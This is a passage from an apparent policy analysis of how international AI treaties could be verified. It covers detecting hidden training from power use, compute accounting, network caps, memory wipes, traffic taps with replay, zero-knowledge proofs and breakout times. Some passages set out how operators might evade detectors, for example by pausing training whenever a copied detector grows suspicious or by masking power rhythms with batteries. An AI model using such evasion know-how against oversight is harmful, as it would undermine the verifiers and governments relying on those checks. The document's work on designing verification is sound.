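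These limits are meant to slow down an AI system that misbehaves, not to verify what a site is for. Many simulations also rely heavily on memory, so a verifier would have to measure how much the limits slowed them too. Even if the limits slowed training by 80 percent, the 100 MW site could still pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under a day.

An earlier attempt to limit one kind of computing eventually failed. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming GPUs that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, so that miners would leave the cards to gamers. Nvidia then accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 miners could bypass the limit completely. A government with its own engineers would probably try harder to bypass a limit on AI work than the miners did.

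### Recognizing AI work from its power use

If the chips can do both AI work and other computing, a verifier has to recognize the work itself. Training has a distinctive pattern of power use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes thousands of chips running near full power for days or months, with sudden drops, lasting only seconds, to 20–25 percent of full power. Power use during inference varies more randomly.

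*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that experiments in 2025 measured this pattern on servers with eight H100s and inferred what a GPU was doing from a computer's HDMI and USB ports. That study and two others from 2026 tested whether a detector could identify training that the operator was trying to hide.

| | Sensors built into the chip | Probe on one chip's power cable | Meter for a whole site |
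|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one H200 | Simulated power readings |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20, though 2 were enough |
| What training had to be told apart from | Inference, simulations, mining, video work | Inference and 25 small test programs | Inference |
| Main result | 98.2% classified correctly | 97% classified correctly | At least 96% of undisguised training detected |
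| Hardest disguises | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 27% of five-minute periods detected, but 87% of day-long runs |

Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own readings of power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. Their data included 65 runs of scientific programs and 36 of cryptocurrency mining. They also disguised training in 421 runs, sometimes as mining or as Fourier transforms, a common scientific calculation. A detector trained without any disguised runs caught between 0 and 91 percent of the disguised training, depending on the disguise. After training on other disguises, it caught 80 to 100 percent.

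The disguises that were hardest to detect came from an evader who had studied the detector. In one, the evader ran a copy of the detector and paused training whenever the copy estimated at least a 30 percent chance that training was under way.

The detector wrongly classified about 3 percent of the 30-second samples of other work as training. If all 35,000 chips at the 100 MW site were running simulations, that rate would produce more than 1,000 false alarms every half minute, so a verifier would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone. The detector also tested only for training, so a site approved just for science could run a chatbot without setting it off.

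Another weakness is that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so the operator could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware would prevent this. Forgery is less of a concern if the verifier trusts a cloud company and suspects only its customers, because the customers don't control the sensors. A customer might still split a training run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud companies could probably detect this, but each company would first have to recognize training on its own machines.

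Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid the forgery problem by clamping a probe around the chip's power cable. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power use when the program updated the model's weights, because the chip spends this step mostly waiting for its memory. The most effective way to disguise training was to hide very small updates among long stretches of inference. All the disguises reduced training speed, by 28 to 69 percent.

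This experiment is less informative about scientific sites than the 97 percent suggests. The non-AI programs were short tests that repeated a single task, such as sorting or copying data, whereas a real simulation combines many tasks. Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training only as inference, but a supercomputer operator would have more reason to disguise it as a simulation. Covering the 100 MW site would take 35,000 probes, unless inspectors checked a random sample of chips.

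One meter for the whole site would be far cheaper. Kimpson and colleagues look for a rhythm in the site's power use. During training, the chips pause about once a second to combine their results, and power drops by around 30 percent. The researchers tested eight ways of hiding this rhythm, and only varying the amount of work between pauses worked well. In a small experiment, this meant training needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. Even so, 25 of 200 simulated runs would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched.

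An operator could also hide the rhythm with batteries that charge during the pauses and discharge between them, unless the meters were close to the racks.

At a scientific site, false alarms may be a bigger problem than disguised AI work. Kimpson and colleagues note that any program with a rhythm similar to that of AI training would trigger their detector. Many simulations advance in small time steps, with processors exchanging results with their neighbors after each one, so a weather model might look a lot like training. The same alarm would be much stronger evidence of training at a web host, where nothing should make thousands of chips pause in unison.

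### Checking the operator's records

None of these signals shows what a computation is for, but the operator's own records might. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies account for all their computing, much as they account for money. They aim to slow AI progress by making companies use less of that computing to improve their models.

1. The company logs every job and the chip-hours it used. For research, it also records who was responsible, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
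2. People and AI models classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable.
3. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much of its equipment was idle. Idle equipment includes spares, broken machines and new racks that aren't yet in use.
4. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and likely errors. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
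5. An outside auditor checks the result.

Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might publish. The figures are illustrative and don't describe a real company.

| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
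| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen count the 2 percent used for training as capabilities work, which brings the total for capabilities work to 66 percent. In their example of a slowdown, that share would fall to 20 percent, and the share used for serving customers would rise to 51 percent.

They concede that the basic version of their scheme would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They worry especially that a company could use computers missing from its accounts or put research in the wrong category, since it could do either without lying outright. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure to cheat.

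An error of that size would be acceptable when checking a fall from 66 to 20 percent, but not when enforcing a strict ban. Six percent of the 100 MW site is about 5,300 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. The 7 percent reported as idle could reach that total sooner if it were secretly running. Inspectors could check the idle share separately by disconnecting those racks and metering them.

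The random sample of projects would be good at revealing widespread mislabeling. If a tenth of the computing in the sampled categories were mislabeled, 30 projects chosen in proportion to their computing would include at least one mislabeled project about 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent were mislabeled, the chance would fall to 45 percent. Someone would also have to recognize the mislabeling from the company's description.

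An auditor could also check the records against the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and comparing this with the hours the chips actually ran. This estimate could be wrong because programs run at anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of a chip's maximum speed. If the auditor assumed that a job ran at 30 percent but the operator got it to run at 40 percent, the operator could finish the declared work in three quarters of the expected time and use the rest for undeclared work. If the auditor assumed 40 percent but the job ran at 30 percent, an honest operator would be unable to explain a quarter of its chip-hours.

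Dean and Larsen's categories distinguish between types of AI work. To use the same method at a site that also does other computing, the operator would have to add categories such as simulation and web hosting. A cloud company would also need more information from its customers, because it may have promised some of them not to keep their data.

### When the definition decides

Bitcoin mining is easy to tell apart from AI because it uses different chips. Web hosting on ordinary processors is also easy to tell apart, as long as somebody adds up the processors' total speed. Simulations are much harder to distinguish from AI training when both run on the same GPUs. To tell them apart, a verifier would need records and power measurements, and probably permission to rerun samples of the work.

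Some computations are both science and AI, and better instruments won't help classify them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI forecasting model alongside its conventional simulation since 2025. An approval for "weather forecasting" would cover both, while one that banned AI would allow only the simulation. Other programs are mostly conventional but use a small neural network for one step that would take too long to calculate directly.

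Some scientific models are also large enough to fall under a strict treaty. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would ban a new training run of that size unless an exception applied, even if its only purpose was biology.

Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could sometimes replace a conventional program with a neural network, so that a verifier could check the work with methods designed for AI. That might make inspection easier, but the replacement would be forbidden at any site whose approval excluded AI.

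I think an approval for a scientific site should avoid the word "AI" and set limits that inspectors can measure. It could allow any neural network that took less than 10²² FLOP to train, and list larger ones by name along with the data they may use. Scientists could then use small networks in their simulations without asking permission, and inspectors would only need to examine the few projects above the limit. The operator would have to log the total training computation for each model, including earlier versions, so that it couldn't avoid the limit by splitting one large training run into many small ones.

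## How can a site approved only to run existing models be kept from training new ones?

An approval that lets a site run existing models but not train new ones is the hardest kind to check, because the chips are supposed to be running and the operator could switch them to training without changing the equipment.

Simple technical signs, such as the precision of the numbers a chip uses, don't help much in telling training from inference. Scher and Thiergart note that Inflection AI has trained a large model with 8-bit numbers, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precision than inference. A verifier could instead check whether a model's weights change in the chips' memory, since training keeps rewriting them. Scher and Thiergart think this check might take up to three years to develop. The power signals in the previous section work only while training and inference use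 power differently, and Ansari warns that the difference may shrink.

Modern training also involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an analysis of verifying inference-only sites, points out that generating and scoring the attempts is a large part of the work. An approved site could therefore do most of the computing for a new model while another site, perhaps a secret one, updated the weights.

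One way to prevent training would be to use chips that can run only one model, with the weights built into their circuits. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes this as possible in theory but impractical, because companies replace their models too often. Another way is to check which programs the chips run. Some processors have a secure area, called a trusted execution environment, that signs a statement of which program ran. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could adapt existing versions to AI inference within two or three years. But a rival government would have to trust the chipmaker, and *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* expresses doubt that governments would trust a commercial vendor to resist its own government.

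The five methods below restrict or record what goes in and out of the racks, or make the operator prove what the racks did. None of them requires the verifier to trust the AI chips.

### Cutting and capping the network

Training needs far more traffic between racks than inference does, so a verifier could remove the fast cables between racks and limit how much data each rack can exchange with the outside world. It would need to do both, because a rack's outside connection can be nearly as fast as the cables between racks and could carry the training traffic instead.

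Each training step produces an update about as large as the model. For a model with a trillion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, that is one terabyte, which takes about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. Ordinary training might produce an update every ten seconds, and a large run needs thousands of them, one after another. Sending a thousand updates at that speed would take more than three years.

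How low the cap can go depends on what the site is allowed to do. The table compares three possible caps.

| Cap for each rack | Time to send one terabyte | What the cap leaves room for |
|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes a second | 2.2 hours | Text and many images, at full speed |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | Text at full speed |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | About five times the average text traffic of a Google rack in 2025 |

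The lowest cap comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* It divides the text Google processed, 480 trillion tokens a month, among Google's estimated 3 million H100-equivalents. That gives about 20 kilobytes a second for a rack with the capacity of 100 H100s. The highest comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification methods. Lucid calculated that a 72-chip Nvidia rack at its busiest could handle about 1.8 megabytes of text a second, or 30 to 60 megabytes if users send a lot of images. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would therefore slow a busy modern rack even if it handled only text. AI models that watch video or a computer screen would be hard to run under either of the lower caps.

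Lucid would also add a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack. This would stop racks from passing work to a particular partner, as they must to train a model too large for one rack. Lucid estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times the size it assumes for today's largest, would take at least 350 times as much computing as usual. At that rate, 10,000 racks would need about four years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. But these figures come from an analysis that Lucid had an AI model produce, and nobody has yet built or attacked the system. The multiple could also fall from 350 to about 25 if the operator chose which racks shared a router, so Lucid wants auditors to oversee random assignments and repeat them regularly.

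The design is much weaker against smaller models. Lucid's estimate covers only models larger than those the racks are supposed to run, and it leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside one rack. A single 72-chip rack could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 weeks without sending anything to another rack, and the 100 MW site has 490 such racks.

Training methods that need little communication are another weakness. With these methods, each group of machines trains its own copy of a model and only occasionally shares a compressed summary of what changed. Researchers have trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way with 20 groups. A rough extrapolation suggests that training a trillion-parameter model under a cap of 10 megabytes a second would take about ten times as long as usual with these methods, and 10,000 times as long with ordinary ones. This is consistent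 with Lucid's figure, which is for a 60-trillion-parameter model that needs at least 16 racks. A trillion-parameter model needs roughly 8 terabytes of memory during training, which fits in one rack. Nobody knows how well the technique would work with the thousands of groups at a large site.

The main attraction of network limits is privacy, because the verifier measures how much data passes through a cable without reading it. But the limits make more work for the operator's engineers. Under Lucid's design, a rack could only receive requests and return answers, so any web searches or programs that the AI model starts would have to run on other machines. A follow-up question might reach a different rack, so the operator would have to resend the whole conversation each time. Lucid expects that companies serving text could adapt with modest changes, but that the rules would be much more disruptive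 for researchers who need to experiment directly on the racks.

### Wiping the racks' memory

A rack that trains a model in secret has to store its progress somewhere. The verifier could require the operator to erase every rack regularly and then reload only approved models. It is hard to prove that a rack has erased everything, because its own software could falsely report that it had.

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has tested a method called proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends the machine a short starting number, from which the machine calculates enough numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. A machine that had kept something else in one of those locations would have to recalculate the missing number. According to Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, that would take at least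 65,536 steps, and the processor in its tests could do only about 40,900 in a millisecond. A correct reply that arrives on time therefore shows that the number was in memory.

Amodo has demonstrated the whole process only on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. It wiped more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all the accessible space on an attached drive. For AI equipment, Amodo measured how fast an Nvidia H200 chip and a server processor could generate the numbers. It scaled up those results to estimate that the process would take 43 minutes for one of the 18 trays in a modern Nvidia rack, excluding the tray's disks.

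Disks are far slower. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill, because its speed soon dropped from the advertised 4,000 megabytes a second to an average of about 160. At that rate, a system with 15 terabytes of disks would take roughly 24 hours to fill, though writing to several drives at once might shorten this.

Some memory also stays uncleared. The operating system and drivers have to stay in memory while the wipe runs, and disks contain spare storage that ordinary software can't reach. By one reading of Amodo's figures, a full rack would have about 110 terabytes of uncleared storage, enough for more than 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Moving the disks out of the racks would remove most of this and avoid the 24-hour wait. Amodo aims to leave less than one gigabyte uncleared. If that means one gigabyte in each tray, a rack would still have about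 18 gigabytes uncleared, or 0.06 percent of its working memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for wipes that clear more than 99.99 percent, so Amodo would have to cut those 18 gigabytes to about a sixth.

Wipes work best with a network cap, which limits how much data a rack can bring back in before the next wipe. The table assumes that each wipe takes 43 minutes and the cap is 10 megabytes a second. It leaves out the time needed to reload the approved model.

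| Working time between wipes | Share of time lost to wiping | Most data a rack could bring in between wipes |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.4% | 6 terabytes |
| One day | 3% | 860 gigabytes |
| One hour | 42% | 36 gigabytes |
| Five minutes | 90% | 3 gigabytes |

A daily wipe would cause the operator little disruption. It would be just frequent enough to prevent a rack from loading an unapproved trillion-parameter model through the capped link, but a smaller model could still be loaded between wipes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore recommends a wipe every few minutes, which at Amodo's present speed would leave almost no time for permitted work.

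The verifier learns nothing about the operator's models from a wipe, since it sees only numbers that it can calculate itself. But it needs to know how much memory each machine has, including the memory in network switches, which Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe. A wipe also doesn't show what the chips did beforehand, so a rack could still train a small model between wipes if it could send the result out before the next one.

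### Recording the traffic and repeating a sample

Network taps with replay can give stronger evidence, because they check whether the site's answers came from an approved model. The method depends on hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing the data even slightly gives a different hash. Someone who holds a hash can't work out the data from it, but can later check whether the data is the same. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes the following process.

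1. A tap on each monitored link calculates hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of racks. The verifier receives only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the data, along with a list of what it was, such as a question and its answer.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random.
4. The operator puts the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside the site. If data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the check.
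5. These computers run the declared model on the same question and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
6. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply one of the computers. If all three agree, they release a short result in a format that everyone agreed on beforehand.

The operator can't make up innocent-looking records afterwards, because the verifier already has the hashes. The operator also can't predict which records the verifier will pick. If a share *f* of the recorded answers is false and the verifier reruns *n* of the recorded answers, the chance of finding at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

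| Share of answers that are false | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 46,000 |

The number of answers a verifier must replay depends on the share that are false and hardly at all on the size of the site, so replay needs only a small fraction of a large site's computing. Lucid estimates that a modern rack can write about 100,000 tokens a second. If we assume that an average answer has 1,000 tokens, the 490 racks at the 100 MW site could produce 4.2 billion answers a day. To have a 90 percent chance of noticing that 0.01 percent were false, the verifier would need to repeat about one answer in 180,000. Even if replay took ten times as much computing as the original work, because it ran on less suitable equipment, one rack could repeat 860,000 answers a day, 37 times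 as many as necessary.

These calculations assume that running the declared model twice on the same input gives the same answer, but often it doesn't. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That small difference may change a word, and then the rest of the answer. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, about 1 percent of the output in current prototypes could come from an undeclared model without arousing suspicion. Rerunning more answers wouldn't help, because the verifier couldn't tell answers from an undeclared model apart from ordinary variation.

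*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that exact replay is possible if the operator records a few details, including the chip model, the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Its author has reproduced the exact arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a fairly small model, with experimental software that isn't yet efficient. Making calculations exactly repeatable may slow them a little. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek already does this in training and reports very little slowdown, while the American company Thinking Machines reports about 5 percent.

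Even perfect replay shows only that the recorded answers were genuine, so the verifier also has to know that the taps recorded everything. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. Inspectors would need to look for undeclared cables and install sensors for radio signals and unusual sounds that could carry data past the taps. Much of the traffic at a real site is software updates, file transfers and engineers logging in. The system works best if the operator can explain all of this traffic too, and nobody yet knows how practical that is.

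Replay is also less informative if the operator may run any program. A training program can give the same result twice, so matching results don't rule out training, and the verifier has to recognise it some other way. The easiest solution is a list of approved models and the code that runs them. Baker and colleagues discuss other tests, such as whether a heavily used model has a declared training history, but say it is unclear which tests would be enough to rule out false declarations.

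The taps look fairly achievable. Stock exchanges already use similar devices, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. In Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, an ordinary server kept up with a test link carrying about 400 gigabits a second when the data came in packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but fell behind with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. That setup needs roughly one server per link, which would take up a lot of space. However, a site that adopted Lucid's cap would need to record only one gigabit a second in each direction for each rack.

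Building a tap that both sides trust is harder. The operator might suspect the verifier's device of leaking secrets, and the verifier would suspect any device the operator had built. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose that processors from both sides calculate the hashes and check each other's results. Their device has been designed but not yet built.

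The isolated group of computers poses the greatest risk to the operator, because one of them belongs to the verifier and handles real questions, answers and model weights. One engineering estimate is that physical isolation could limit any leak to about 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take 250 years, but a customer's private question or a valuable idea for training models could leak in seconds. Who may see such evidence is partly a political question, covered in a later section.

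### Proving the work without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof could remove that risk. It shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The operator would first publish a hash of an approved model's weights. It could then prove that a certain answer came from running those weights on a certain question, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights. Most current systems still reveal the model's general structure, such as its number of layers.

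Proving what a model computed takes much longer than the computation itself. In one set of tests on tiny models, proving that a model had produced a single token took over a million times as long as producing it. The ratio has been lower for larger models by some measures. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, the chip could do the pass itself in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long.

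The two results aren't directly comparable. The tests on tiny models proved the chip's exact arithmetic, including its rounding, and covered one token at a time. Proofs work more naturally with whole numbers, and a simplified whole-number version of the tiny models was about ten times faster to prove. But its answers sometimes differed slightly from the original models' answers, and an operator could use these differences to hide a small amount of data in each token.

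People disagree about whether random sampling makes proofs practical even when each takes a million times as much computing as the token it covers. The argument in favor is that an operator that sets aside a thousandth of its computing for these proofs can prove one token in every billion. The 100 MW site would produce a billion tokens about every 20 seconds, so it could prove around 4,200 a day. By the formula for replay, that gives a 90 percent chance of noticing if more than about 0.05 percent of the tokens were false.

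The objection is that each token depends on everything before it. If a conversation contains 10,000 tokens, the proof may have to cover all of them and would take about 10,000 times longer. The site could then complete only one proof every two or three days, and an operator could falsify all its output for five days with a 10 percent chance of going undetected.

Defenders of sampling reply that the operator could save the model's intermediate results for the earlier tokens and publish hashes of them, so that each proof would cover only the latest step. The proofs would then take less computation, but a cheater could hide more data, because a false step could alter about 30 kilobytes of intermediate results instead of only the few bytes of a token. A billion false steps could hide 30 terabytes, or 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Whether that matters depends on how much of the data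 the operator could get past the network cap. Until someone tests the idea on a large model, the million-fold figure isn't enough to tell whether the method is practical.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, want to prove facts about training itself, such as how much computation a run used. They acknowledge that other researchers consider such proofs impractical for the largest models, but argue that this isn't a fundamental limit. The proofs would help where an approval allows small training runs, but they would be attractive only if they added no more than a few percent to the cost of training.

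Like replay, a zero-knowledge proof can show that an approved model wrote a certain answer, but not that the chips did nothing else that day, so the verifier would still need taps to record the traffic. Programming errors are another danger, because they have made some earlier proof systems accept false statements without anyone noticing.

### Limiting the size of each piece of work

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) suggests a way to rule out large training runs without identifying the program being run. The method relies on the fact that inference naturally breaks into small, separate pieces. One user's question and answer don't depend on another user's, but each step of a training run depends on the steps before it.

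They call a site's work "compartmentalized" if its recorded traffic divides into pairs of inputs and outputs that meet three conditions:

- Each input is smaller than a set limit.
- Each output is smaller than a set limit.
- The site can reproduce each output from its input with no more than a set amount of computation.

The calculation may also use a fixed copy of the model and its code, whose hash the operator has already given the verifier. It may not use anything else a rack has stored in the meantime.

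A very long question of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. Suppose the operator secretly wanted to train a model on a trillion tokens, 30 to 100 times fewer than a modern large model uses. Reproducing the finished model in one piece would require all of the training data as input, about 2 terabytes, which is a million times as much as the long question. The computation would exceed the limit by a similar factor.

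The operator could try to divide the training into small steps, but each step would need the current state of the model as input. For a large modern model, that state is roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, which is 5 to 10 million times the size of the long question. So the operator would exceed the input limit however it divided the work. To get under the limit by compressing the data, the operator would have to shrink it at least a millionfold.

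This makes replay much less intrusive. The operator could repeat a random sample of pieces on its own computers, and the verifier would check only each piece's size, how much computation it took and whether the hashes matched. The verifier wouldn't need to read the questions or know how the model works. Ordinary users should also see little effect, as long as the limits leave room for the longest legitimate requests. Services that remember a user from one day to the next would have to include those memories in the input.

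The margin is smaller for the kind of approval described earlier, which forbids training above 10²² FLOP. Training a model that uses 70 billion parameters for each token would reach that limit after about 24 billion tokens. That is still 24,000 times the length of the million-token question, but some forms of fine-tuning change only a small part of a model and carry much less data from one step to the next. Reuter and colleagues claim to rule out only "frontier" training, meaning runs that produce the most advanced models.

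They argue that no training algorithm could get around their limits, even one designed to do so. Their argument relies on a question being far smaller than a training run, so it doesn't depend on recognising any particular training method. This gives it an advantage over power signals, which an operator can learn to imitate. But the verifier still has to know that the taps capture all the traffic, and that the operator's computers can't make a computation look smaller than it is.

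### What exists and how good it would have to be

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets targets for several of these methods. It assumes that a cheating government has about 5 percent of its computing in secret data centers. That is a reasonable assumption, since intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden weapons were typically off by 15 percent. The secret sites could update a model while the approved ones generated the attempts for reinforcement learning. Network limits alone might barely slow this, because the approved sites would need to send out only the most useful attempts.

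Any one of three measures would probably make training new models impractical with today's algorithms: frequent wipes, very accurate replay, or accounting for at least 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory by adding up what the declared work should have needed. Memory may be easier to account for than computation, because chips running existing models often use less than half of their capacity for arithmetic.

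| Method | Target | What people have done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits | None, since they aren't enough alone | Designs and estimates |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes, clearing over 99.99% | A full wipe of a Raspberry Pi, and an estimate of 43 minutes from tests of AI hardware |
| Taps and replay | Less than 0.01% of traffic hidden | Speed tests on a real link, exact replay of a small model, and prototypes that leave about 1% |
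| Accounting for computation or memory | Over 95% | No robust demonstration |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | None given | Working proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Limits on each piece of work | None given | Theoretical arguments and calculations |

More complete tests are under way. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines taps and replay on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its results, including the failures. These tests are much smaller than a site with 490 racks, but they are the first that could show how well the methods work against a determined opponent.

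The person who proposed the targets at first called it an open question whether they could be met quickly, but after talking to more people decided that they were feasible and expected prototypes for some within months. The measures might then slow training for at least a year before someone found a way around them. That estimate assumes that AI systems are not themselves rapidly inventing new training algorithms. If they were, all the methods here would need frequent review.

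None of these measures would stop an approved model from writing training data for a new one. The 100 MW site could produce about 4.2 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 30 trillion a week, which is about as much text as companies use to train some of today's large models. Every answer would pass replay because it would come from the approved model. To prevent this, the approval would have to restrict who may receive the answers and whether they may train on them, and the verifier would have to check company logs at both the site and the recipients.

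## How much warning would verification give?

Every method described so far can miss something or take time to work. In practice, a verifier needs to learn of a violation while somebody can still stop it. How long that leaves depends mainly on the breakout time, which runs from the start of a violation to the point where it yields a significant result. For computing, the formula is simple:

Breakout time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

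A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 100 MW site has, would reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, the whole site does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches the limit in 25,000 seconds. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
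|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |

Most of the earlier estimates assumed 8-bit numbers, which would halve these times.

GPT-4's training run is a rough check on the formula. OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The formula gives 78 days for that many A100s at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed. The reported run was somewhat longer, which suggests that the chips averaged about a third of their maximum speed.

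Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP would break the draft treaty's rule but wouldn't necessarily produce anything dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deliberately sets the limit below the level at which MIRI expects danger from current algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much compute to train. A verifier that discovers a violation after a day may therefore still have time to prevent serious harm.

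However, a cheater could start from an existing model. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The MIRI draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in 42 minutes.

### Restarting, interpreting and responding

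If a site is off, the operator has to restart it before the breakout time begins, which gives the verifier extra warning. The verifier then needs some of that time to work out what an alarm means, and governments need some to respond. In the worst case, the operator starts cheating just after a check and nobody notices until the next one. The longest gap between checks that still leaves time to act is therefore:

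Longest gap = restart time + breakout time − time to interpret − time to respond

Restart times range from minutes for a locked breaker to months for a building that never received its chips. A trial at a real site would make these rough estimates much more reliable.

More ambiguous alarms take longer to interpret. A steady current in a circuit that should be dead can be interpreted quickly. A suspicious rhythm in the power use of an operating data hall might come from a weather simulation, so the verifier might need days to examine records and rerun some of the work.

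Negotiators over a nuclear test ban faced a similar problem in early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, each number reflected a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

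According to the article, better evidence often exposes more secrets. An operator who fears spying may therefore resist the inspection that would explain an alarm, and the argument over access uses up warning time.

Responses can take even longer. New Jersey took almost two months to fine DataOne after inspectors saw its generators. An international response would involve rival governments and whatever penalties they had agreed on. To save time, the MIRI draft calls for gathering chips in a limited number of declared sites, partly because other countries could disable them more easily there.

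A lock in the chips could respond much faster. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, chips would eventually have software that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time. With an offline licence, the chip stops when the licence expires, without anyone having to decide to stop it. But to keep 100,000 H100-equivalents below 10²⁴ FLOP, licences would have to expire at least every seven hours.

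### A locked breaker and a sealed store

The timeline below compares two ways of keeping a site's 100,000 H100-equivalents switched off. The chips either stay in their racks with the breakers locked or are kept in a sealed store some distance away. The operator breaks the seals at time zero.

The timeline for the store assumes that the first racks take two days to arrive and start work, and that the rest come online steadily over the next 19 days. It also assumes that the operator begins training on the first racks without waiting for the others, which is the worst case for the verifier.

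| Time since the seals broke | Chips behind locked breakers | Chips in a sealed store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | All chips are running | Crews are loading trucks |
| 8 hours | Training passes 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing is running |
| 2 days | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The first racks start |
| 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Training passes 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 21 days | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | All chips are running |
| 29 days | Training passes 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
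| 40 days | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Training passes 10²⁶ FLOP |

Removing the chips increases the warning from eight hours to about five days before the operator can reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the operator had to install and test everything before starting, the warning would be three weeks. The increase is proportionally smaller for a very large training run, because the computing alone takes a month.

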